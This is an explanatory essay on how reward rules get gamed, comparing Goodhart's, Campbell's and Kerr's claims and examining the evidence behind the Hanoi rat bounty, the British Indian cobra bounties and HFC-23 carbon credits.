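# The Letter and the Spirit of a Reward Rule: How Rewards Come to Defeat Their Purpose

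## What are the letter and the spirit of a reward rule?

A reward rule offers money or another benefit to whoever meets a stated condition. The condition usually stands in for something else that the rule's author wants. In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi, fearing bubonic plague, tried to reduce the number of rats by offering residents one cent for every rat's tail they delivered. As *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells it, thousands of tails came in, but live rats without tails soon appeared in the streets and some people began to farm rats for the bounty. The rat farmers followed the letter of the rule by delivering tails, but worked against its spirit, which was to reduce the number of rats.

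A few terms make such cases easier to compare. The *designer* is the person or body that writes a reward rule to reach a goal. The *agent* is whoever or whatever the designer pays, selects or trains under that rule. The *intent*, or spirit, is everything the designer wants from the rule, including unstated conditions. Hanoi's officials surely did not want anyone to raise rats, but their offer of a cent per tail did not include that condition. The *rule*, or letter, is the set of stated conditions for the reward. Since no city can constantly count its rats, the designer bases the reward on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The *token* is the object or record that an agent hands over as proof that the rewarded event took place.

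John and colleagues use the terms regulator, goal, agent and proxy. "Regulator" is their word for the designer, which they define broadly as the part of a system that pursues a goal by influencing agents through some kind of feedback. They want the scheme to cover peahens choosing mates and the brain's dopamine system as well as governments, so neither the regulator nor the agents need to be conscious. They do not distinguish the proxy from the token, although the difference can matter a good deal when people reward other people. Hanoi's officials at first paid for whole rat corpses, then switched to tails when the heaps of corpses became a nuisance. They still meant to reward the death of a rat, but the new token no longer proved it, because a rat can lose its tail and live.

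### Gaming, fraud, side effects and the cobra effect

People use "gaming the system" to mean several different things, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a head teacher wants pupils to read well and enjoy it, and offers them one pound for every library book they read from the first page to the last and enter in a reading log.

| Term | Hanoi, 1902 | The school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer | The colonial government | The head teacher |
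| Agent | Rat catchers and residents | The pupils |
| Goal | Fewer rats | Pupils who read well and enjoy it |
| Rule | One cent for each tail | One pound for each book read to the end and logged |
| Proxy | The number of tails | The number of books in the log |
| Token | A tail | An entry in the log |

One pupil picks the thinnest books in the library and runs her eyes over every page, finishing twenty books in an afternoon. She is *gaming* the rule, which means meeting its stated conditions in a way that does not serve its intent. The word does not necessarily imply blame. John and colleagues put "gamed" in scare quotes because the agents can equally be described as responding rationally to their incentives.

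Another pupil fills his log with books he has never opened. That is *fraud*, since he collects the reward by falsely claiming to have met the conditions. A teacher can catch him by asking how one of the books ends. Checking the stated conditions won't catch the skimmer, because she really did turn every page, so the head teacher must change the rule to stop her.

The border between the letter and the spirit depends on exactly what the rule states, and people dispute where it lies. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described one such dispute in a 1979 paper on measuring the effects of social programmes, reprinted as Campbell (2011). In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each child's score rose on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to specific questions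 on the final test. They defended themselves by the letter of the rule, arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test and that they had delivered it. Most observers thought teaching the answers was a scandal, but when Campbell wrote, they still disagreed about the milder practice of drilling children on similar questions taken from other tests.

A third pupil reads every book carefully and logs it honestly, but by the end of the year she no longer opens a book unless someone pays her. Her loss of interest is an *unwanted side effect* rather than exploitation, and it could happen even if every pupil followed both the letter and the spirit of the rule. The rule can have this effect and still succeed, if her reading has improved.

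None of the three is a cobra effect in the strict sense, in which a reward for removing something leads agents to produce more of it. The name comes from a story about a bounty on cobras in colonial Delhi, and many writers use it for any *perverse incentive*, that is, any reward or penalty that encourages behaviour contrary to its designer's purpose. The head teacher rewards reading because she wants more of it, not to get rid of anything, so the worst that pupils can do by overproducing is to submit large numbers of log entries for books they barely looked at.

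For a strict cobra effect, the example needs a nuisance. Suppose the library has too many torn books, and the head teacher pays a pound for each damaged book that a pupil brings in for repair. Pupils now have a reason to tear sound books, so a payment meant to remove damage causes it. The number of torn books on the shelves may not rise, because if pupils hand in each book as soon as they tear it, the school only loses money. The problem gets worse when pupils tear books faster than they hand them in, or when the payments stop and a stock of torn books remains.

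A cobra effect can also be either gaming or fraud, depending on the wording of the offer. Pupils who tear books are gaming an offer that covers "any damaged book", but if it covers only books that pupils *find* damaged, they are also lying. Some cases only look like cobra effects. Campbell mentions rumours, from remedial education programmes in general, of people giving the opening test in a way that kept scores as low as possible, so that the later gain would look larger. A strict cobra effect would require them to make children less able, but if the rumours are true, they only lowered the scores.

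### What Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr claimed

Writers on failed incentives usually cite one of three statements from the 1970s. The statements are about different things, but writers often treat them as interchangeable.

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and Andrew Crockett investigated whether the quantity of money could be used to predict movements in output and prices, and the first results suggested quite a stable relationship, according to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018). Related regularities soon broke down. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank of England study, compared its equations' forecasts for 1971 to early 1974 with what had happened. Narrowly defined money had behaved much as expected in all but a few quarters, but total holdings of broad money had grown persistently faster than predicted. The study attributed this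 to new arrangements for competition and credit control, introduced during 1971, which had changed how the deposit banks behaved.

In the 1975 form of his law, Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that these regularities were real but depended heavily on the institutions in place when statisticians collected the data. In a 1984 version, Goodhart named a government as the party relying on the regularity and dropped the cautious "tend to". In both versions, a relationship between two quantities collapses, and this can happen without anyone cheating.

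The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) records that she was following an earlier restatement by Keith Hoskin. Her wording is much broader than Goodhart's because it covers every measure, and taken literally it is false. Davies gives two counterexamples in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure of what the thermostat is meant to control. The number of smallpox infections remains a very good measure of progress towards eliminating smallpox, even when a health service is working hard to reduce it. On this reading, Goodhart's warning applies to designers who target something they believe to be *related* to what they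 care about.

Davies is right about the wording, though the smallpox example needs some care. The goal is fewer infections, but a ministry receives only a count of *recorded* infections, and a district paid for a low count could stop recording them. Davies allows for this and treats gaming as a wider problem than the one Goodhart had in mind.

It is close to the problem Campbell had in mind. He proposed two "pessimistic laws" and vouched for them only "for the U.S. scene". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that greater use also makes the indicator more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example of police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves, shows both effects. Some forces under pressure to raise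 the rate corrupted the indicator by failing to record complaints, or by holding them back until they had solved the crime. Police and prosecutors also struck bargains in which a burglar caught in the act got a lighter sentence the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell was drawing on, believed that many of these burglars had not committed the crimes they confessed to. Such bargains damage justice itself, whether or not anyone uses the clearance rate.

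Campbell also supported the first law with a comparison. Chicago had elaborate safeguards for its elections and hardly any for its census, yet people there distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently nothing political had depended on the census. He admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". It shows that both kinds of corruption happen but gives little idea of how often.

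The management scholar Steven Kerr wrote about the reward itself in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated reprint of a 1975 essay. He starts from the observation that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". The folly is the designer's, because someone who rewards A while hoping for B should expect A. Campbell's account of Soviet industry is a good example. When planners judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, it made the largest nails, and when they judged it by the number of nails, it made the smallest. Kerr's claim does not require a statistical relationship that once held and then broke, since A and B may never have had much to do with each other.

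### When the measure fails and when the goal suffers

None of the three implies that rewarding a proxy leaves the goal further from being achieved than it would be with no reward.

Suppose that before the school began paying under its original rule, Ana read and logged twelve books a term and Ben four. The log accurately showed who read more. After a term of payments, each has logged thirty books, but Ana has read only fifteen properly and Ben seven, and they have skimmed the rest. The log no longer distinguishes them, as we would expect from Strathern's sentence, but both children are reading more than before. If Ana had instead read only eight books properly and Ben two, the goal would have suffered, and the log would still show thirty each. A head teacher who sees only the log cannot tell whether the payments have increased or reduced proper reading.

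A diagram by John and colleagues helps to explain why. Some actions serve both the proxy and the goal, such as reading a new book with attention. Others serve only the goal, such as rereading a favourite that is already in the log, or only the proxy, such as skimming. The designer rewards the proxy to encourage actions that serve both, but the reward also tends to draw agents towards those that serve only the proxy, possibly at the expense of those that serve only the goal. The net effect on the goal depends on the size of each shift and can be positive or negative. John and colleagues therefore use *proxy failure* to mean that the proxy diverges from the goal, and say explicitly that the failure need not be complete. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, also allow for different degrees of failure when they describe pushing a useful metric to the point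 where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", though a designer would much prefer ineffective to harmful.

Campbell comes nearest to asserting harm, since his second law is about the process and not just the number. But a distorted process can still do some good. He reports that employment offices which rated their staff by the number of people placed in jobs got staff who concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. That is a bad result for the neglected, and it is quite compatible with a rise in the number of people who found work. With Kerr the gap is wider still. If nobody was doing B before the reward for A came along, nobody can stop doing it. (Some of Kerr's own cases are harsher, with the reward going to the very behaviour that the designer hopes to discourage, but that is a fact about those cases and does not follow from the title.)

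A spoiled measure therefore damages the goal only if something else is also true of the case. Either the rewarded activity takes time or money away from something that was serving the goal, as when Ana gives up careful reading in order to skim, or it harms the goal directly, which in this section happens only with the torn books and the farmed rats. John and colleagues note that their general diagram would need an additional negative arrow from the proxy to the goal to fit Hanoi, because breeding rats increased their number as well as diverting effort from killing them.

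## What is documented about the Hanoi rats and the Delhi cobras?

That additional arrow rests on the assumption that people in Hanoi bred rats. The name "cobra effect" comes from a similar story about snakes in Delhi, but the evidence is much stronger for the rats. A historian traced the rat story to French colonial records, although those records are thinner than most retellings suggest. A search of newspapers and government papers from British India found an old rumour about cobra breeding, but no actual breeder.

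### The Hanoi campaign of 1902

Modern accounts of the rats go back to Michael Vann, a historian at California State University, Sacramento. In the spring of 1995, while researching the urban history of French Hanoi in the colonial archives at Aix-en-Provence, he ordered a file called "Destruction of Animals in the City" because the title was odd. As he recalled in a 2020 interview with Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, it held about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed in the city's first and second districts between April and July 1902. The daily count was a few hundred at first, but soon reached 7,000 to 14,000 on many days and more than 20,000 on the highest. It then fell to a few thousand, a few hundred, a few dozen and, on the last page, zero, and nothing in the file explained why.

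The daily forms show only that somebody reported a great many dead rats, so the evidence that people exploited the bounty has to come from other documents. Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he looked for an explanation in a few other archival sources, some memoirs and medical records, first in Aix and later in Marseille, Paris and Hanoi. He published an article on the rats in 2003. In 2018, he and the artist Liz Clarke published a graphic history that includes a selection of primary sources.

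The colonial government was partly responsible for Hanoi's rats. After seizing the city in the 1880s, the French built themselves a quarter of wide avenues and villas, and in the 1890s they added running water, flush toilets and modern sewers. About nine-tenths of the population lived in the crowded Old Quarter, which had little more than gutter drains. Brown rats arrived on ships and trains from China and thrived in the new sewers, which offered plenty of shelter and had no predators. French residents reported rats climbing up the outflow pipes and out of their toilets.

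This would have been unpleasant at any time, but plague had recently spread from Yunnan in southern China to Canton, Hong Kong and India, and in 1898 the French researcher Paul-Louis Simond had identified the role of rats and their fleas in spreading it. Vann's interviews differ on whether the disease had already reached Hanoi. He told Franceschini and Gilbert that officials feared its arrival, but in Saigoneer's 2019 article *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, he describes it breaking out in French homes. Either way, the officials had good medical grounds for wanting fewer rats. Their ultimate goal was less plague, so the number of rats was already a stand-in for that goal before they offered any reward.

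The government began by sending paid crews of Vietnamese rat catchers into the sewers, where they had to wade through human waste to hunt rats that might be infected. According to Saigoneer, the crews killed thousands of rats in the first week and 20,114 on their best day, 12 June. Vann told Franceschini that Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt rats and went on strike. The authorities then offered the reward to the public, asking only for tails so that city hall would not have to deal with the corpses. For a while, health officials thought the plan was very good.

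According to Vann, the authorities took about three months to discover what was going on. After the rat hunt failed, they turned to quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and often their homes, and seizing corpses. Vann thinks these measures did more to contain the disease than the hunt had, and that the people of Hanoi hated them.

### Cutting tails, farming rats and smuggling them

Retellings tend to run together three practices that had different effects on the number of rats and left different kinds of evidence.

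A person who cut off a rat's tail and let it go earned the same reward as one who killed it. This left the rat population as it was, and the released rat could go on to produce young with tails. The evidence for cutting and releasing is the most direct, because people saw live rats without tails. Vann told Gilbert that they were running around just outside Hanoi, and Saigoneer describes them hobbling around the city itself. A single tailless rat might have escaped from a trap or a dog, but a conspicuous number of them soon after the city began buying tails is hard to explain unless people were cutting off tails and releasing the rats. Neither account gives a figure for the sightings, so we cannot tell from them what share of the tails came from living animals.

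The tailless rats led officials to investigate further, and in the Gilbert interview Vann says they found locals in suburban villages raising rats for their tails. This farming makes the Hanoi case a cobra effect in the strict sense. Figures on farming would be the most useful, but in his interviews Vann does not say how many farms the French found or how many rats were in them.

His two accounts also describe the farms differently. In the Franceschini interview, the same people farmed rats, cut off their tails, and then released them to breed more. That would be an odd way to run a farm, because the farmers would then have to catch the offspring. The version he gave Gilbert, in which officials noticed mutilated wild rats first and found the farms later, makes more practical sense.

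The French discovered the smuggling last. Vann told Gilbert about a black market that brought tails to Hanoi from all around Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam, but he told Franceschini that a network brought in rats and other rodents. The two versions would have had different effects. Killing a rat in a distant village and sending its tail to Hanoi at least removes a rat, though not one that threatened the city, and Hanoi ends up paying for pest control across a whole region. Bringing live rats into the city also brings in their fleas, and adds to the problem whenever a rat escapes. If tails from other rodents also earned the reward, the clerks had trouble telling what kind of animal a tail came from, as well as where the animal had lived and whether it was dead.

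None of Vann's interviews quotes the wording of the offer, so it is hard to say how much of this was gaming and how much was fraud. If the city promised a cent for a rat's tail, all three practices met the stated condition. If it promised a cent for a rat killed in Hanoi and accepted the tail as proof, people who released the rat or imported the tail were lying, but a farmer who killed his rats in the city was not.

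Most of what Vann knows about the exploits comes from French records. He told Saigoneer that the Vietnamese point of view was harder to find. For that, he drew partly on nationalist poems, which people recited in public, and on police reports about demonstrations. None of the accounts quotes a rat farmer. Colonial officials may well have exaggerated the farms, but they probably didn't invent them to excuse a failed policy, because the discovery made them look foolish. Vann describes them as furious that the locals had outsmarted them at such expense.

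### Where the accounts of Hanoi disagree

Sources disagree even on simple facts. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* takes its figures from the travel site Atlas Obscura and describes the records as disorganised and incomplete.

| Point | One version | Another version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busiest day | 20,114 rats on 12 June (Saigoneer, from Vann) | 20,112 rats on 21 June (Saigoneer, from Atlas Obscura) |
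| Reward for a tail | One cent (both Saigoneer articles) | "A few cents" (Vann to Franceschini) |
| Start of the bounty | April 1902 (Franceschini) | Opened to the public only after the crews' peak on 12 June (Saigoneer) |
| First month of the daily forms | April (Franceschini) | "March or April" (Gilbert) |

Some of these discrepancies are minor. The two figures for the busiest day differ by two rats, and the two dates have the same digits in reverse order, so somebody probably miscopied one of the dates. Both figures fit Vann's "over 20,000", so the size of the reported peak is fairly secure, but its date is less certain. As for the first month, Vann told Gilbert that the file held between 100 and 120 sheets. If there was one sheet for each day and the last was for 31 July, the file began no earlier than 3 April.

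The date of the public bounty matters much more, because it determines what the famous figures measure. If the city began buying tails from everyone in April, the forms record the results of the public bounty. Three months from then would be July, and the collapse in the count would coincide with the discovery of the farms. Some of the 20,000 rats counted on the busiest day might then have been farmed, smuggled or still alive. If the public offer came only after 12 June, most of the forms record the work of the sewer crews. The peak would then have nothing to do with residents delivering tails, and a strike by the crews could explain the collapse just as well as the end of the bounty.

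The two versions may be compatible. Saigoneer writes that the French *extended* the one-cent bounty to the public, which suggests that the crews were already earning it. If so, payment per rat began in April, the public joined in around mid-June, and the authorities found the exploits in July, three months after the campaign began but only weeks after the public offer. This is a guess, but it would limit how many rats the farms could have bred. Saigoneer reports that a pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 young a year, or roughly five to nine in seven weeks. Farms only seven weeks old could have supplied some tails, but probably not many of the hundreds of thousands of rats in the file.

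The counts are weak evidence for any precise figure. Vann told Franceschini that French colonial statistics should be treated with caution, and that the daily count of dead rats, like the count of plague cases and even the city's population, "was really a best guess". Once the city accepted tails, an official who recorded 8,000 dead rats may have counted 8,000 tails without knowing how many rats were dead. Vann says only that hundreds of thousands of rats *seemed* to be killed.

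Vann told Saigoneer that the French were angry because their money was "actually increasing the number of rats in Hanoi". Rat farms and live imports would be expected to have that effect, but Vann was describing what the officials concluded. None of the accounts mentions a count of living rats before or after the bounty.

The campaign could also have failed without any cheating. A city with 200,000 adult rats, half of them female, would produce between about 9,600 and 19,200 young a day if each pair had 35 to 70 young a year. Many of those would die early, and nobody knows how many rats Hanoi had, but even if people really killed 10,000 rats a day, the population might not visibly shrink. Saigoneer reports that, before the public bounty began, population modelling had already shown that the rats were breeding faster than the crews could kill them. So the lack of a noticeable drop in rats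 after weeks of collecting tails did not by itself prove that people were cheating, and the tailless rats and the farms are better evidence of it.

The later plague deaths add little evidence about the bounty's effects. The Saigoneer article, which follows Atlas Obscura, reports that at least 263 people, most of them Vietnamese, had died in an outbreak by 1906, and attributes the outbreak to the city's infected rats. By then, ships and trains had been arriving from infected ports for four years, and the article gives no evidence connecting those rats with the bounty.

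John and colleagues write that people set their rats free once the payments stopped. This is plausible, but Vann doesn't mention it in either interview, and neither Saigoneer article does. In Vann's account, people released rats while the bounty was still running so that the rats could breed. The cobra story does end with a mass release, and that ending may have been carried over into the rat story. Until someone points to a document that supports the claim, it is safer to leave it out.

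### The snake bounties of British India

In the usual version of the cobra story, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras in Delhi and people bred cobras to collect it. When the government found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, leaving more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert used the anecdote for the title of his 2001 book on mistakes in economic policy, *Der Kobra-Effekt*, which gave the effect its name. Even writers with a better example repeat the story as fact. Saigoneer's 2019 article describes the rat farms, then explains that people call such outcomes the cobra effect because of the snakes bred in Delhi.

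*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, checks the cobra story against newspapers from 1868 to 1894, a natural history journal and official papers in the National Archives of India. The Society, an Indian snake rescue and conservation organisation, has a stake in discrediting the story because it opposes killing snakes as a way of managing them and regards the story as a racist caricature of Indians as cunning opportunists. But it gives dates for its documents and archive references for the official ones, so readers can check them without relying on the Society's interpretation.

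The bounties certainly existed. Joseph Fayrer, the senior medical adviser at the India Office in London, estimated in 1878 that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year in India, and doctors had no reliable treatment for a cobra bite. The Bombay government had been paying for dead snakes since 1857 or earlier. The Madras government began in 1872 with two annas, worth threepence, for every venomous snake. In March of that year it paid for 74 snakes. In March 1873 it paid for 425,057, and the total for the year exceeded 1.25 million, at a cost of £15,728. (The published sums match the published counts at threepence a snake, so the bookkeeping is at least consistent.)

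On 28 May 1873 the Madras government halved the reward to one anna and restricted it to cobras. That September a London newspaper, the *Morning Advertiser*, repeated a medical journal's report suggesting that the government had regretted its generosity. The report also contains the earliest breeding allegation that the Society quotes, which is that some local people had bred cobras "on purpose to get the rewards". Its writer was not persuaded, because he thought Madras had so much uncultivated scrub that people could catch an almost unlimited number of snakes.

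The Society concludes that the government was worried about the cost rather than about breeding. The terms of the order support this more strongly than the Society notices, because a government that believed people were farming cobras would probably not have stopped paying for every venomous snake except the cobra. Halving the reward would have discouraged breeders, but it would also have saved money on honest catchers. Madras did not end the bounty with its 1873 order, and Fayrer still listed it at one anna in 1878. The order was therefore not followed by the story's ending, in which the payments stop and the breeders release their cobras.

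In Bengal, the problem at first was that hardly anyone took part. A six-month trial offered two annas a cobra, about a day's pay for ordinary work. It began in November, a bad season for finding snakes, and in the Howrah district catchers had to bring the cobras in alive, on a journey of several hours. Most divisions reported no cobras, and in December 1874 a newspaper called the trial an almost complete failure.

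Two years later the *Driffield Times*, an English local paper, reported that people in Bengal had killed 82,391 cobras in 1875, and repeated an insinuation that nine-tenths of them had been raised in back yards. The Society finds the idea of more than 74,000 home-grown cobras absurd. It attributes the jump to the season, since a bounty that ran through the rains would bring in far more snakes. It is probably right about the season, though the reward may have helped too, since by 1878 Bengal was paying four annas, twice the rate in the trial. But "nine-tenths" was obviously an exaggeration, and showing that it is absurd doesn't rule out that a much smaller share of the cobras were home-grown.

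By 1877 the idea had reached official papers. The Bombay government was reviewing its figures for the previous year, when people had destroyed 140,828 snakes in the district of Ratnagiri and 9,980 in neighbouring Satara. Snakes were still killing many more people than any other animal. The government considered raising the reward but decided against it, because there could be "little doubt" that this would encourage people to breed snakes. As the Society points out, that was a prediction. The officials cited no breeder, investigation or expert.

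### Eggs that looked like a breeding business

Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether people were breeding snakes in confinement for the reward. The society's honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, replied on 8 June 1887 that this was "highly improbable". He went through the venomous species of Satara and Ratnagiri. As far as he knew, no cobra had ever bred in confinement. He thought Russell's viper and the saw-scaled viper, which bear live young, were unlikely to reproduce outside a carefully built snake house, and he said the krait was not common in those districts.

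Phipson also offered an explanation for the rumour. People who worked in the jungle often picked up snakes' eggs. They could not claim a reward for an egg or be sure it would produce a venomous snake, so they kept the eggs until they hatched and claimed the reward for any hatchlings that qualified. People may occasionally have kept a pregnant saw-scaled viper for a short time for the same reason. Phipson saw little or no harm in keeping the vipers, and thought the government should encourage people to collect eggs.

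The explanation is persuasive because a visitor who found a pot of hatching cobras in someone's hut would naturally have taken it for a breeding business. Unlike a breeder, though, an egg collector takes existing snakes out of the wild, which reduces the wild population as long as the collector kills the young. The government may still have got poor value for its money, since many hatchlings would have died in the wild before they could bite anyone. That is a reason to pay less for a hatchling than for an adult, but it does not make the collector a cheat. Phipson says only that the rumours are "probably" founded on this practice, and the Society quotes nothing to show that he had traced any particular rumour to its source.

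Fayrer made a more general argument in a note of 24 November 1891, which the Indian government circulated to the provinces the following January. He called the breeding objection futile because venomous snakes grow too slowly for rearing them ever to pay. He was urging this "again", so he had evidently answered the objection before.

Fayrer wanted the government to pay for dead snakes through an organised system of rewards across India, so he had every reason to play down the possibility that people would breed them. The Society is therefore wrong to consider him an especially good witness because he supported rewards and was no conservationist, though his reasoning may still be sound.

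### How strong is the case against the cobra story?

The Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. How much this proves depends on how likely breeding was to leave such records. The lack of prosecutions is fairly weak evidence, because raising a snake and handing it in may not have been illegal.

The Bombay papers are stronger evidence. In 1877 officials there were arguing against a higher reward, and finding a single snake farm would have settled the argument, but they mentioned none. In 1887 they were still asking naturalists whether breeding happened at all, which they would not have needed to do if they had found a farm. So Bombay's officials probably knew of no case after more than a decade of suspicion, whereas the authorities in Hanoi found farms within about three months.

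None of this rules out a few people quietly raising cobras somewhere in India. Phipson gave an opinion based on what he knew about the animals, and the passages that the Society quotes do not describe a search of any villages. He was also writing about two districts of western India, fourteen years after the allegation in Madras, on the other side of the country. The Society quotes no document about Delhi. The city then belonged to the province of Punjab, where Fayrer listed a reward of two annas a snake, so a bounty there is plausible, but there is no sign that anyone bred snakes to collect it. The Society's verdict that the story "almost certainly never happened" is reasonable for the complete tale, with its discovery, cancellation and mass release, because events on that scale in a major city ought to have left some trace. For small-scale breeding, the evidence shows only that nobody has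 documented a case.

Some dishonesty in India's wildlife bounties is documented, though it is more ordinary. The Society notes that Fayrer's 1878 paper describes officials in earlier schemes who falsified records or paid inflated claims. These officials administered the reward and could commit this fraud without any snakes.

### What each story can be used for

Hanoi is the better template, and Vann has suggested renaming the cobra effect the "rat effect". It works best as an example of a bad token, with the tailless rats as the visible result. It also shows what happens when a designer cannot tell where a token comes from, since a tail from a distant province looked the same as one from the sewers of the French Quarter. The farms are good evidence that people will raise a pest if someone pays for pieces of it, provided one accepts accounts that reach us through French officials and a single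 historian. Nobody recorded how many rats people farmed or how many were alive in the city, so we cannot tell from Hanoi how large such a business becomes or whether it outweighs the honest killing.

The cobra story can still serve as a thought experiment, as long as it is presented as one. As historical evidence, the Indian papers are more useful for showing the opposite mistake. The Bombay government rejected a higher reward, at a time when snakes were killing more people than any other animal, because it was sure that its subjects would exploit the money. It waited ten years before asking anyone who knew about snakes whether such exploitation was possible.

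## Where has the manufacture of a rewarded quantity been measured?

Nobody in Hanoi or British India recorded how many animals people raised for a bounty. Better figures exist for three later schemes, in which chemical plants earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas, a US Army base paid hunters for pig tails, and American officials bought guns from the public. The chemical plants have by far the most data, because they had to report their production to earn the credits.

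### A waste gas worth more than the product

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Manufacturers make it by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride. Fluorine usually replaces two of the three chlorine atoms in a chloroform molecule, but in a small share of molecules it replaces all three, which produces the waste gas HFC-23. Plants make between 1.4 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, according to the *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, which a technical panel of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) wrote in 2010. Operators normally want to keep this ratio low, because HFC-23 uses up fluorine they have paid for.

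Factories in developing countries used to vent HFC-23, a gas that warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, created a way to pay them to stop. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project in a developing country earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Industrialised countries could buy the credits and count them towards their own emissions targets. The intent was to cut emissions where doing so cost least.

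Michael Wara, a researcher in environmental law at Stanford, calculated in 2007 what a plant could earn this way. A plant that made 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 3 tonnes of waste HFC-23 would earn 3 × 11,700 = 35,100 credits for destroying the waste, worth €351,000 at €10 each. On Wara's estimates, the destruction cost about €9,000 and the HCFC-22 sold for about €160,000. China taxed its plants' credit income at 65 per cent, which would still leave such a plant about €123,000 of it. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports that the price of a credit later peaked above €24, and that 19 of these projects received more than 540 million credits, around a third of all that the CDM issued.

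At these prices a plant had a reason to make HCFC-22 that nobody wanted, or to run its process badly so that it produced more HFC-23 as waste. The extra HFC-23 did no direct harm as long as the plant destroyed it, but each credit allowed a buyer to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in return for the destruction of gas that would otherwise never have existed.

In 2004 the carbon-market researcher Lambert Schneider and a colleague warned the UN that credit income would greatly affect the economics of HCFC-22. The CDM's executive board responded with two caps. A plant could earn credits on no more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. The waste ratio used to calculate its credits was capped at the lowest it had achieved in any of those years, or at 3 per cent if that was lower. Together the caps served as the *baseline*, the estimate of what would have happened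 without the reward.

### What the plants did at the caps

Plants could have inflated the past production used to set their baselines, since the treaty was already three years old by 2000. Wara found that participating plants raised their output of HCFC-22 by about 50 per cent between 2002 and 2004, whereas market analysts had predicted 33 per cent. He could not tell whether they were meeting demand or trying to secure a higher cap. He also found that their waste ratio in the baseline years averaged 2.99 per cent, almost exactly the ceiling. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because the standard international estimate was already 3 per cent and individual plants ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 per cent.

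Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, concluded from the projects' own data that the plants made significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request to change the rule, gives the details for each plant, drawing on 163 monitoring reports.

Eleven of the 17 plants that had received credits ran at their credited waste ratio or just above it, although the ratios had generally varied much more before the scheme. Gas above that ratio earned nothing, so the plants had no reason to exceed it by much, but they lost money whenever they fell below it. They may have stopped trying to improve, so this pattern alone doesn't show that they made *extra* gas.

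Two plants provide a better test. Each used up its yearly allowance of HCFC-22 early and then spent a whole reporting period unable to earn credits. Both produced much less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 during that period than when they could earn credits. The plant in Changshu, China, averaged a ratio of 1.1 per cent from December 2008 to April 2009, while its lowest ratio in the baseline years had been 1.64 per cent. If it could always have run at 1.1 per cent, about a third of its credits were for gas that it did not need to make. For every 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, that comes to 5.4 tonnes of HFC-23 and some 63,000 credits.

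The cap on output affected production just as clearly. The UN panel counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the cap, six that exceeded it and two that stayed under it. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it had used up its allowance, shut down in April 2008, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year.

Some of this has innocent explanations. The panel pointed out that the waste ratio also depends on how hard a plant is running and on the type and age of its catalyst. How hard the plant was running does not explain the result at Changshu, where output was in its usual range during the five months of low waste. A fresh catalyst might, but both plants would have needed one just as their credits stopped, and the benefit would have had to disappear when the credits resumed. The stop-start production is harder to interpret. It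 shows that the crediting year governed when plants ran, but a plant that stopped in April may have made no more over the whole year than it would have sold anyway. The panel also thought that credited plants could have taken business from uncredited ones, so that the world's total output of HCFC-22 did not rise. Even then, emissions might rise, because the plants losing business were probably newer and produced less waste per tonne.

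### Did the credits do more harm than good?

The plants did destroy HFC-23, so the perverse incentive alone does not prove that the scheme as a whole failed. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of the gas fell between 2005 and 2010, and the fall closely matched the reported reductions.

Some of the plants also destroyed gas above their caps, for which they received no credits. A study from the research institute Resources for the Future, covered by Carbon Pulse, compared these uncredited reductions with the excess credits and found that the two may have cancelled out. Destroying uncredited gas makes up for an excess credit only if the plant would otherwise have produced and vented that gas, and the UN panel said only that this was at least partly so. The study is still a good reason not to treat every credit from these plants as worthless, but it does not change the finding that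 particular plants made more waste gas when doing so earned them credits.

A separate complaint is that the buyers overpaid. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, while industrialised countries were likely to pay €250 million to €750 million for it through credits. This would have been a poor bargain even if no plant had changed its output.

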